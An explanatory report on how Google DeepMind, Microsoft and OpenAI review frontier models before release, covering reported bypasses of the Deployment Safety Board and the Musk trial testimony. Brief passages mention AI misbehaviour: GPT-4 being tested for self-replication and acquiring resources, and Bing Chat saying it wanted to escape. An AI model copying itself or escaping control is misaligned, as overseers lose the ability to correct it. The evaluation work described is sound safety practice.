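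The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model, and Google obtained assessments from specialist outside firms including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. For the earlier Gemini 1.5, some outside groups tested full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google says that outside evaluators design their own tests and that their results go periodically to the internal team and its governance groups, but it does not describe any right for these evaluators to vote on a release or delay it.

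Google then published a report on the tests and on why "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". Launch Review presumably made the decision, since it approves model releases, but Google mentions neither that forum nor the RSC in its case study of Gemini 3. Google says a fair amount there about the evidence but very little about the meeting where someone judged it sufficient, such as whether any reviewer objected or asked for more testing.

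### The 2026 reorganisation

Google DeepMind changed its chief executive in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was handing the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice-president overseeing Gemini development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

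Kavukcuoglu therefore runs both the teams that build Gemini and the laboratory whose forum approves its release. Hassabis was in much the same position, so the conflict of interest isn't new. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that, at the time of the change, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models in the meantime, and several top researchers had left for competitors. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Asking for another month of testing is harder when a model is already late, although neither executive mentioned release reviews in his message.

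Google then decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team supplies evidence to the reviewers. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story after reviewing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The *Journal* also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

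The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members worried that the move would make their research less independent. They also feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so fail to ask the right research questions. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would become less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

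Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The worry about the team's independence in global affairs is plausible. A study that finds psychological harm among chatbot users would be inconvenient for colleagues who lobby against new rules on chatbots, and a manager there might prefer a softer conclusion. But the team wasn't independent in Google DeepMind either, because it belonged to the organisation that wanted to release the models. Global affairs also has some history with this work, since Kent Walker was its head when he announced Google's three-level review structure in 2018.

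The worry about access is harder to answer, partly because Google once made the same argument. In 2024 it moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to *Building for our AI future*. Two years later it wanted its responsibility staff to be closer to one another. Both aims are sensible, but someone who tests a model for biological risks probably gains more from talking to the people training it than from sitting near other responsibility teams. The statement includes no promise that the team will keep its access to Gemini's developers. The staff raised their fears before the move took effect, however, so those fears aren't evidence that a test has since gone wrong.

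The reorganisation's effect on the RSC is unclear. King was vice-president for responsibility, so she may have moved with the team, perhaps along with the staff who prepare the council's assessments. Neither the August announcement nor Blueprint for Free Speech's account of the transfer mentions her, Ibrahim or the council. If the RSC still meets inside Google DeepMind, some of the evidence it needs may now come from a division that doesn't report to Kavukcuoglu.

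## How the joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board was set up

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. Microsoft built its best-known AI products on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI also sells itself. Google, by contrast, both trains and sells Gemini, so one parent company controls both decisions.

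The clearest accounts of the board are two statements that Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) prepared for the British government's AI summit, both dated 26 October 2023. Each describes the board in only a paragraph or two.

### Why one model needed a shared review

In 2023 OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore put a model into a product before OpenAI had released it. Suppose OpenAI held back a model for three months because it gave useful advice on making poisons. The delay would achieve little if Microsoft had already built the same model into a search engine. OpenAI could likewise undo a delay at Microsoft by releasing the model first.

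The companies also wanted different things from the partnership. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had argued in a memo that Microsoft needed a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, its cloud service, GeekWire reported. He meant a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build, an advantage Google already had. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion in total. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted access to the resulting intellectual property, according to GeekWire. A 2023 contract gave Microsoft greater rights to some of it, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports.

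Microsoft had good reason to turn each new model into products quickly. But it also sells software to banks, hospitals and governments, and an assistant that misbehaved could damage those relationships. OpenAI's reputation depended on having the strongest model, and it needed Microsoft's money and computers to train the next one. Either company could want to release sooner than the other, depending on the product.

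If Microsoft and OpenAI both have to wait for the same approval, neither gains by going first. A joint board also includes people who don't report to the chief executive who wants the launch, which is rare on an internal council. But both companies profit from a release, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and its future revenue. A member who objects to the other company's product may also need that company to approve their own company's launch a month later. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft supported government licensing for highly capable models. A regulator would have neither of these conflicts of interest.

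### What sent a model to the board

A model went to review if it reached capability thresholds that the two companies had defined together. Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria, by contrast, depend on what a product might do to people. Neither company gives the thresholds in its statement. They could be scores on particular tests, or they could rest on a judgement that a model was much stronger than the last one, which would leave more room for argument.

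Microsoft says the review took place before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A downstream deployment puts the model into another product, such as a search engine. Covering both makes sense because Microsoft's customers may be the first people to use an OpenAI model. In 2022, for example, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before the safety board had approved it, according to a letter from Warren and Trahan, members of Congress.

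It is less clear whether a model that had passed once needed another joint review for each later product. Repeating the review would have been a lot of work, since Microsoft constantly adds AI features to its software. The DSB probably concentrated on the model itself, because Microsoft describes doing its own safety review of the model inside a product after the joint review.

A joint review included "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do. Developers have to investigate this because a model trained on a huge range of text picks up skills nobody deliberately taught it. A fixed set of tests detects only the skills someone thought to include, so some testers need to explore more freely. For example, testing a model's medical knowledge won't reveal that it can also find security flaws in software.

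According to OpenAI, the process strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly covered the risk of misalignment. The board dealt with deployment and had no say in whether to train a model. By the time it met, OpenAI had already paid for the training, and both companies presumably had products waiting for the model.

### The GPT-4 review

The companies established the board's processes in 2021, and OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first deployment that qualified for review. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on an older model in November 2022, presumably fell below the threshold, even though it did far more than GPT-4 to bring chatbots to the public. A threshold based on a model's abilities can miss a launch that brings a familiar model to far more users. According to Microsoft, the board had reviewed "several frontier models" by October 2023.

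For the GPT-4 review, teams prepared what Microsoft calls "detailed artefacts", which recorded how the two companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models.

OpenAI's pre-release tests suggest what the records contained, although OpenAI doesn't specify which results the board saw. In one test, red-teamers researched weapons questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without making the answers less accurate, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone wasn't enough to develop a weapon. Outside cybersecurity experts found that the model could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It could draft convincing deceptive messages if the tester supplied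 background on the target. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help.

A board would still find results like these difficult to judge. Several hours is a small part of a weapons programme that takes years, but saving them might matter more to someone who would otherwise have given up. After the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. Neither company attributes these changes to the DSB or lists any conditions the board set. Aether also examined GPT-4 before its release, in one of its Laser studies.

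Microsoft's own review then covered Bing Chat, the search assistant that used GPT-4. Red teams attacked the application, and other testers used it normally to look for problems that would affect well-meaning users. Microsoft developed ways to measure how often the assistant produced harmful content or made claims its sources didn't support. The safeguards included links to source websites, filters on the output, and a limit on exchanges per conversation, because long conversations tended to drift. Microsoft released the product in stages so it could fix problems before more people had access.

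### Who decided, and how

Neither company's statement names any of the board's members, gives the number from each company, or describes a voting rule. If each company had half the seats and approval needed a majority, either company's members could block the other's launch by voting together, but if OpenAI had most of the seats, Microsoft's members could do little more than advise.

OpenAI says the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy" a model above the threshold, which suggests that the board could block deployments by either company. This wording is the best evidence of the board's power. Microsoft uses the vaguer term "review". If a launch did need approval, a tied vote should have kept the model from users, but neither company confirms this in its statement or names anyone who could overrule the board.

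Neither source mentions whether the companies' contract required the approval. A contractual right would have been stronger than an internal policy, because one company's chief executive couldn't have waived it alone.

Both companies describe the board as working before a launch, and neither mentions a power to withdraw a product afterwards. If a serious problem emerged in Bing Chat, Microsoft could take the product down itself, but OpenAI's members had no stated way to force Microsoft to do so through the board. They might have had to wait until another model or product needed approval.

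### One board or two

The companies called the DSB joint, but later accounts often refer to a safety board belonging to OpenAI. Warren and Trahan call the body that hadn't approved the India test "OpenAI's safety board". Futurism reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass "an internal safety board". Covering the trial, Lopatto (2026) writes that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, described the methods of "OpenAI's safety board" as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

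These were most likely the same board. OpenAI described the DSB as joint, and its 2023 statement mentions no second safety board run by OpenAI alone. The evidence is strongest for the India test, because both companies confirm that the joint board reviewed GPT-4. Reporters may have left Microsoft out because the letter and the trial were mainly about OpenAI's conduct.

It is less clear that Murati's testimony refers to the joint board. OpenAI had an internal process before a model reached that board, so "internal" could refer to a step in that process. Microsoft's own deployment safety board, which reviews applications, adds to the confusion.

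### How Microsoft approves frontier models now

In February 2025, Microsoft published a separate procedure for its own most advanced models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI laboratories had made in May 2024. Microsoft published a revised version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a year after the first.

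The first step is a quick screening called a leading indicator assessment. Staff test a model on general abilities that tend to precede dangerous ones, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. They test it during training, before release and then at least every six months. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined these as significantly outperforming the best existing models in one ability, or outperforming them in most abilities. Under that definition, a Microsoft model that only matched a dangerous competing model might not have qualified. The 2026 version keeps the term but omits this definition.

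In the deeper assessment, evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it extra tools or training it further on the task. They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a model is a medium risk if it helps an unskilled person with simple phishing, and a high risk if it gives someone with modest skills meaningful help in mounting a highly disruptive attack. The evaluators also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models they can download. This is a sensible way to measure what one release changes, but the same model could get a lower rating as competitors release stronger ones.

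Microsoft made several changes in the second version:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need screening | Those built for, or expected to have, frontier capabilities, and any whose initial training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws in the EU, California or New York, and those that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
| Dangers tracked | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
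| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When the model's risk profile changes materially |
| Discussion of the framework itself | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The new dangers don't have risk levels yet because Microsoft is still working out how to test for them. The change to repeat assessments makes the procedure less strict in one respect, because someone now has to notice that the risk has changed.

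A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that lower its rating to medium or low before release. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. As written, this goes further than the DSB, which had no authority over training.

The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation for deployment, which must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the company can release the model securely. The executives must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft doesn't name these officers, but they probably include Scott and Brad Smith, who lead its Responsible AI Council. The procedure is subject to internal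 audit and oversight by Microsoft's directors, but the framework gives no outside company a vote.

An OpenAI model can come under this framework if Microsoft trains it further using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A model that Microsoft adds to Copilot with only light changes would probably come under the company's general AI rules instead.

### Whether the board survived October 2025

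OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025 and revised its agreement with Microsoft. Under a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), its Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the non-profit foundation, not of the new for-profit company, and keeps the authority the non-profit's board gave it in September 2024. The two parts of OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right". The committee oversees safety processes for developing and deploying models, so its work overlaps with the DSB's, but its approval right could either replace the joint board or exist alongside it.

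Microsoft doesn't mention the DSB or OpenAI in the 2026 framework, but this is weak evidence that the board has ended, because the framework mainly covers Microsoft's own models. In a summary of its progress in 2025 and 2026, Microsoft reports a new programme on risks from frontier AI capabilities but doesn't connect it to the board.

The Deployment Safety Board's present status is unknown. In 2023, both companies said they expected or were prepared for it to change. OpenAI also planned then to use lessons from the GPT-4 review in its own Preparedness Framework, under which its Safety Advisory Group now reviews safety evidence. If the board has closed, each company still has its own release review, but neither can use the board to stop the other from releasing a shared model.

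## Reported bypasses of the Deployment Safety Board

Former OpenAI staff, and the reporters and lawyers who questioned them, have described three episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In 2022 Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly before the DSB had reviewed it. In winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told the company's directors that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. In 2023 he reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, didn't need a review. Only the India test looks clearly like a bypass. Murati testified that she made sure GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed, and the account of the three features concerns what Altman told the directors, not whether anything was released without approval.

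### How the episodes became public

OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). They took him back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. Reporters then looked into what he had allegedly concealed and found that the allegations partly concerned safety reviews.

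More details emerged in a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of secretly turning a charity into a business, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

The witnesses testified under oath, which makes their accounts more reliable than anonymous quotations in the press. But lawyers chose the questions, and Musk's side wanted examples of carelessness and dishonesty and had no reason to ask about reviews that went smoothly. Musk also owns a competing AI company, xAI.

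Toner testified that the directors fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" and not any single cause, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026).

### The India test

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023. It quickly became notorious, telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that journalists then discovered people in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing there to November 2022 and mentions complaints about similar behaviour then.

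This early coverage was about the chatbot's behavior, but the more serious question for the DSB was which model it used. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified on 7 May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan had already made the same claim in their letter.

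Microsoft's February 2023 statement doesn't contradict Campbell. A spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. GPT-4 didn't exist in 2020, so the first tests must have used an older model, but Microsoft could have changed the model later without renaming the chatbot. The spokesperson was also answering questions about odd conversations, not about whether a safety board had met. Comparing the date GPT-4 first answered a member of the public in India with the date the DSB approved it would show whether public testing began before approval.

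Microsoft said in October 2023 that a model above the threshold needed review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Bing is a downstream product, and the people using it in India were members of the public, so on a plain reading the test needed approval.

Someone on the Bing team could still have believed that the test didn't need joint review. Search engines constantly test changes on a small share of users, and the engineers who run these tests don't usually think of them as releases. GPT-4 was also the first model to qualify for a joint review, so nobody had been through the process before. Microsoft published its description of the rule about a year after the test, so staff may have had different wording in 2022.

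These are reasons to suspect confusion as much as defiance, but they also suggest a weakness in the rule for when approval is required. A rule about "release" or "deployment" leaves staff to decide whether a trial counts as either. The companies could have avoided the argument by requiring approval before anyone outside Microsoft and OpenAI used the model. Google DeepMind's rule on safety cases has a similar gap for use before general availability.

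Campbell said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She argues that a company learns whether its safety process works by following it when little is at stake. Staff who skip a review because a model seems harmless are making the judgment that the reviewers were supposed to make.

Microsoft and OpenAI already had a threshold for review, and GPT-4 was above it. A threshold makes sense because reviews take time, and employees will soon look for ways around them if a company requires one for every harmless product. But an informal exemption for models that seemed safe enough would have made the written threshold pointless.

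It is also easier to call the model low-risk now than it was in 2022, when testers were still finding out what it could do. The Indian users had found some real problems. According to Semafor, a Microsoft manager first wrote on Twitter that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without such complaints, then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some. If the product team hadn't noticed the complaints, it could hardly have passed them on to the DSB. An early test is most useful to a safety review if the reviewers know about it and receive the results.

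Campbell was neither a director nor an executive, and may not have known who approved the test. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, wondered why Musk's side had called her, given her position. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it has no bearing on what happened in India.

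Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Criticizing him for this is fair only if he knew about the test, because Microsoft ran the product. The directors had no authority over Bing, but they were responsible for a company that had agreed to a joint review, and they would have wanted to know if its partner had gone ahead without one. They might have asked for a contractual right to stop such tests, or at least for prompt notice of the next one.

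### The three GPT-4 features

The dispute over GPT-4's features also dates from 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter that the joint safety committee with Microsoft, evidently the DSB, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

This is a press account, so it is weaker evidence than Murati's sworn testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, considers Hagey's article by far the best-researched account of the firing, and the details here are fairly specific. Still, even a good reporter depends on what people remember and choose to share. Toner, who reportedly found the discrepancy, later voted to fire Altman and lost her own seat when he returned.

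If the story is accurate, the directors received false information, but this doesn't show that OpenAI released the other two features without approval. The company may have held them back, changed them, or obtained DSB approval later.

Altman could also have reported three approvals instead of one without lying. He might have thought that the DSB had finished with all three, treated a conditional approval as final, or repeated what a subordinate told him. These explanations would still reflect poorly on him. He was speaking to people whose job was to oversee him, about features he apparently knew were controversial, and a chief executive in that position should check his facts first.

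Altman has rejected the general accusation of dishonesty. Ortutay and O'Brien's report of his testimony contains no answer about these approvals.

The DSB could easily have prevented the mistake by keeping a written record of the version of each feature it examined, the date, the decision and any conditions. A director who heard that the DSB had approved three features could then have asked to see an entry for each. IRBs already put their refusals in writing, and the joint board had even more reason to do so because people at two companies needed to know its decisions.

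A director who had only the test results couldn't have worked out from them what the DSB concluded, or whether it concluded anything. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Two competent reviewers could therefore look at the same results and disagree.

The directors evidently couldn't count on management to keep them informed. Toner testified that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the directors not knowing much. She took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that all the directors had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In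 OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but she agrees with Toner on this point.

The ChatGPT launch wasn't a bypass of the DSB, since the older model it used presumably fell below the threshold. OpenAI could follow the joint review process fully and still surprise its own directors. The DSB's rules, as the two companies described them, covered what the DSB had to see but didn't require reporting anything to OpenAI's directors.

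Checking a chief executive's statement against a one-page record is ordinary oversight, though one could object that directors shouldn't be reading a technical committee's minutes. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on non-profits, told the jury that directors oversee a company's officers and don't manage the organisation themselves, Piedmont Exedra reported. McCauley testified that by the end the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them. With access to the DSB's decisions, they could have confirmed at least some of it themselves.

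### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. Models like this are difficult cases for a rule that uses capability to decide when a review is required. Cheaper models reach more people, and changes made for speed can alter how a model behaves, but a second full review may seem wasteful if the model does roughly what the last one did. Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review became a subject of dispute at OpenAI.

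In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had determined that a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

She had gone to Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became chief strategy officer. She testified that his account didn't match Altman's, so she had the DSB review the model as a precaution.

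Peters doesn't name the model. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from the sworn testimony of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, on 1 October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the other directors, with a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called this dispute "the Turbo matter", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy that somebody retyped for an internet forum. Both accounts involve the same three people and the same board, so they almost certainly describe the same event. The section's title also makes it more likely that the "internal safety board" in earlier coverage of Murati's testimony was the DSB.

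The day after the court played Murati's deposition, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made the more serious claim that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

| | Murati | Musk's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| What Altman said | The legal department had determined that the model didn't need DSB review | No review was required |
| Whether that was true | No, as she understood it | No |
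| Whether the DSB reviewed the model | Yes, she made sure of it | No, Altman released it without a safety review |
| Form of the claim | Sworn testimony | An assumption in questions to an expert witness |

Murati's account is clearly better evidence of whether a review took place than Schizer's opinion. She was the chief technology officer and was describing something she had done herself. Molo asked Schizer to assume certain facts and give an opinion about them. Schizer replied that directors can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. That may be right, but it doesn't help establish whether the conduct happened, which was not Schizer's role to judge.

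The two versions could be partly compatible if the review finished after some customers already had the model. Molo would then be right that the release came first, and Murati would be right that the DSB saw the model. Nothing in Peters's report supports this, but he doesn't give the review's date or result, so it remains possible.

#### How strong the case against Altman is

Sutskever's memo is not independent evidence against Altman, because all the screenshots in the relevant section came from Murati. Eddy established that Sutskever had never asked Kwon about the matter. Sutskever also didn't know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He had believed what Murati told him. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said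 he had not, but that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

The accusation therefore depends mainly on Murati and the messages she kept. She has some reason to be critical of Altman, since she later founded a competing company. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She probably would not have said this if she simply wanted to damage him.

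She established that Altman and Kwon gave her different answers, and that she didn't believe Altman's. She called the difference "misalignment". Altman could have invented the legal opinion, turned a hedged answer such as "probably not, but let me check" into a firm one, or spoken to a different lawyer. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time, Sutskever couldn't remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, another lawyer might have advised Altman. Neither Peters's report nor the published parts of Sutskever's deposition include an account from Kwon.

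Altman testified on 12 May 2026. According to Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court*, Molo asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and then cited Murati and McCauley. Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Ortutay and O'Brien report nothing from him about GPT-4 Turbo, Kwon or the DSB. His general denial does little to narrow the possibilities, since it is compatible both with an honest mistake about the legal department and with Murati being wrong.

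#### Who could exempt a model

Even by Murati's account, the DSB was nearly bypassed but did review the model. It did so because she doubted what Altman had told her and asked a colleague. If she had been busier or had trusted Altman more, the company might have released the model based only on what he had told her.

Sending the question to lawyers was odd, because the trigger was a capability threshold and lawyers have no special knowledge of whether a model can write better malicious code than its predecessor. They could reasonably interpret the agreement with Microsoft, for instance on whether a faster version of a reviewed model counted as a new one. But such an opinion should be in writing, with a name on it, and the DSB's members should receive a copy. That would have given Microsoft's members a chance to object.

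The directors heard about the dispute through Sutskever's memo, which included message screenshots that Murati had given him. One or more of the independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for such evidence. Sutskever sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he was afraid that it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

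This secrecy made it harder to check the facts. Sutskever sent the memo without showing it to anyone else at OpenAI except, probably, Murati. Asking Kwon whether he had exempted the model would have risked alerting Altman. Sutskever testified that the directors' process was rushed because they were inexperienced, and Murati complained that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Directors with a routine right to see the DSB's files could have checked them without telling anyone why. They would have learned whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, which Sutskever still couldn't say two years later.

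### What the trial decided

The jury gave its verdict on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours. It found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims and didn't rule on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors' unanimous verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, DW reported.

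The jurors therefore decided nothing about the India test, the three features or GPT-4 Turbo, or about whether Altman told the truth about the DSB. Because the claims were brought too late, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

A verdict on the merits might not have settled these facts either. Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves at its expense. The safety reviews were supporting evidence about the company's priorities and Altman's character. The jury could have found for Musk based on the Microsoft investment alone, or against him while believing everything Murati said. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal about a missed deadline would be unlikely to establish whether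 the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release.

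## How OpenAI and Anthropic executives receive release advice

In December 2023, a month after its directors fired and rehired Sam Altman, OpenAI set out who decides whether to release its most capable models. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews safety evidence internally and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The directors can reverse it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a comparable policy that it rewrote in February 2026.

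### The 2023 rules

Under the first version of the framework, a Preparedness team tested models and reported to the SAG. Aleksander Madry, who led the team while on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to send a report every month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*. The SAG would then send recommendations to Altman and the board. This was a sensible precaution because directors wouldn't have to rely on Altman's version of the advice. He had reportedly misinformed directors about which GPT-4 features had passed a safety review.

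The team rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It planned to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with the safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. For example, a model that enabled someone who had taken an introductory biology course to make a biological weapon would rate high, and OpenAI would have to lower that rating to medium before release.

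### What changed in 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium ratings and kept two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

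| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that speeds up AI research |
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or below with safeguards | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A rating of high or below with safeguards | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards during development |
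| Final decision | Leadership, which the board can reverse | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can reverse |

OpenAI had come to think it was a mistake to rerun the capability tests on a model with safeguards and treat the lower score as the model's real risk. A model that refuses every question on a test will score badly, but an attacker may still find a wording that gets it to answer. Under the new version, staff therefore examine how well each safeguard performs. This produces better evidence but removes the score that ruled out a release. Reviewers have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and an executive can dispute their judgement more easily than a rating.

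OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and now relies on other measures, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. An unusual ability to persuade voters would therefore no longer trigger a review by the SAG. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with Microsoft's procedure, explains how OpenAI complies with laws in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for who decides on a release.

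### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI staff first have to establish whether the company's Preparedness Framework covers a model. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some powerful agents that only employees will use, and major changes to existing models, such as letting customers train them further. A smaller version of a reviewed model usually needs no new safeguards unless its abilities have increased unexpectedly. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. That is an improvement on what happened in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, when Altman reportedly cited a legal opinion that the model didn't need a review.

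Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. They give it the best tools available and treat the result as a minimum estimate of its ability. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts.

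If the model has reached the High threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. If the concern is a user who wants to poison people, staff could argue that the model refuses to help even when the user tries to trick it, or that monitoring would catch the user in time. They could also limit access to trusted customers. These arguments don't cover a model that does harm on its own initiative, so staff have to address that danger separately. They might show that the model reliably follows instructions, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

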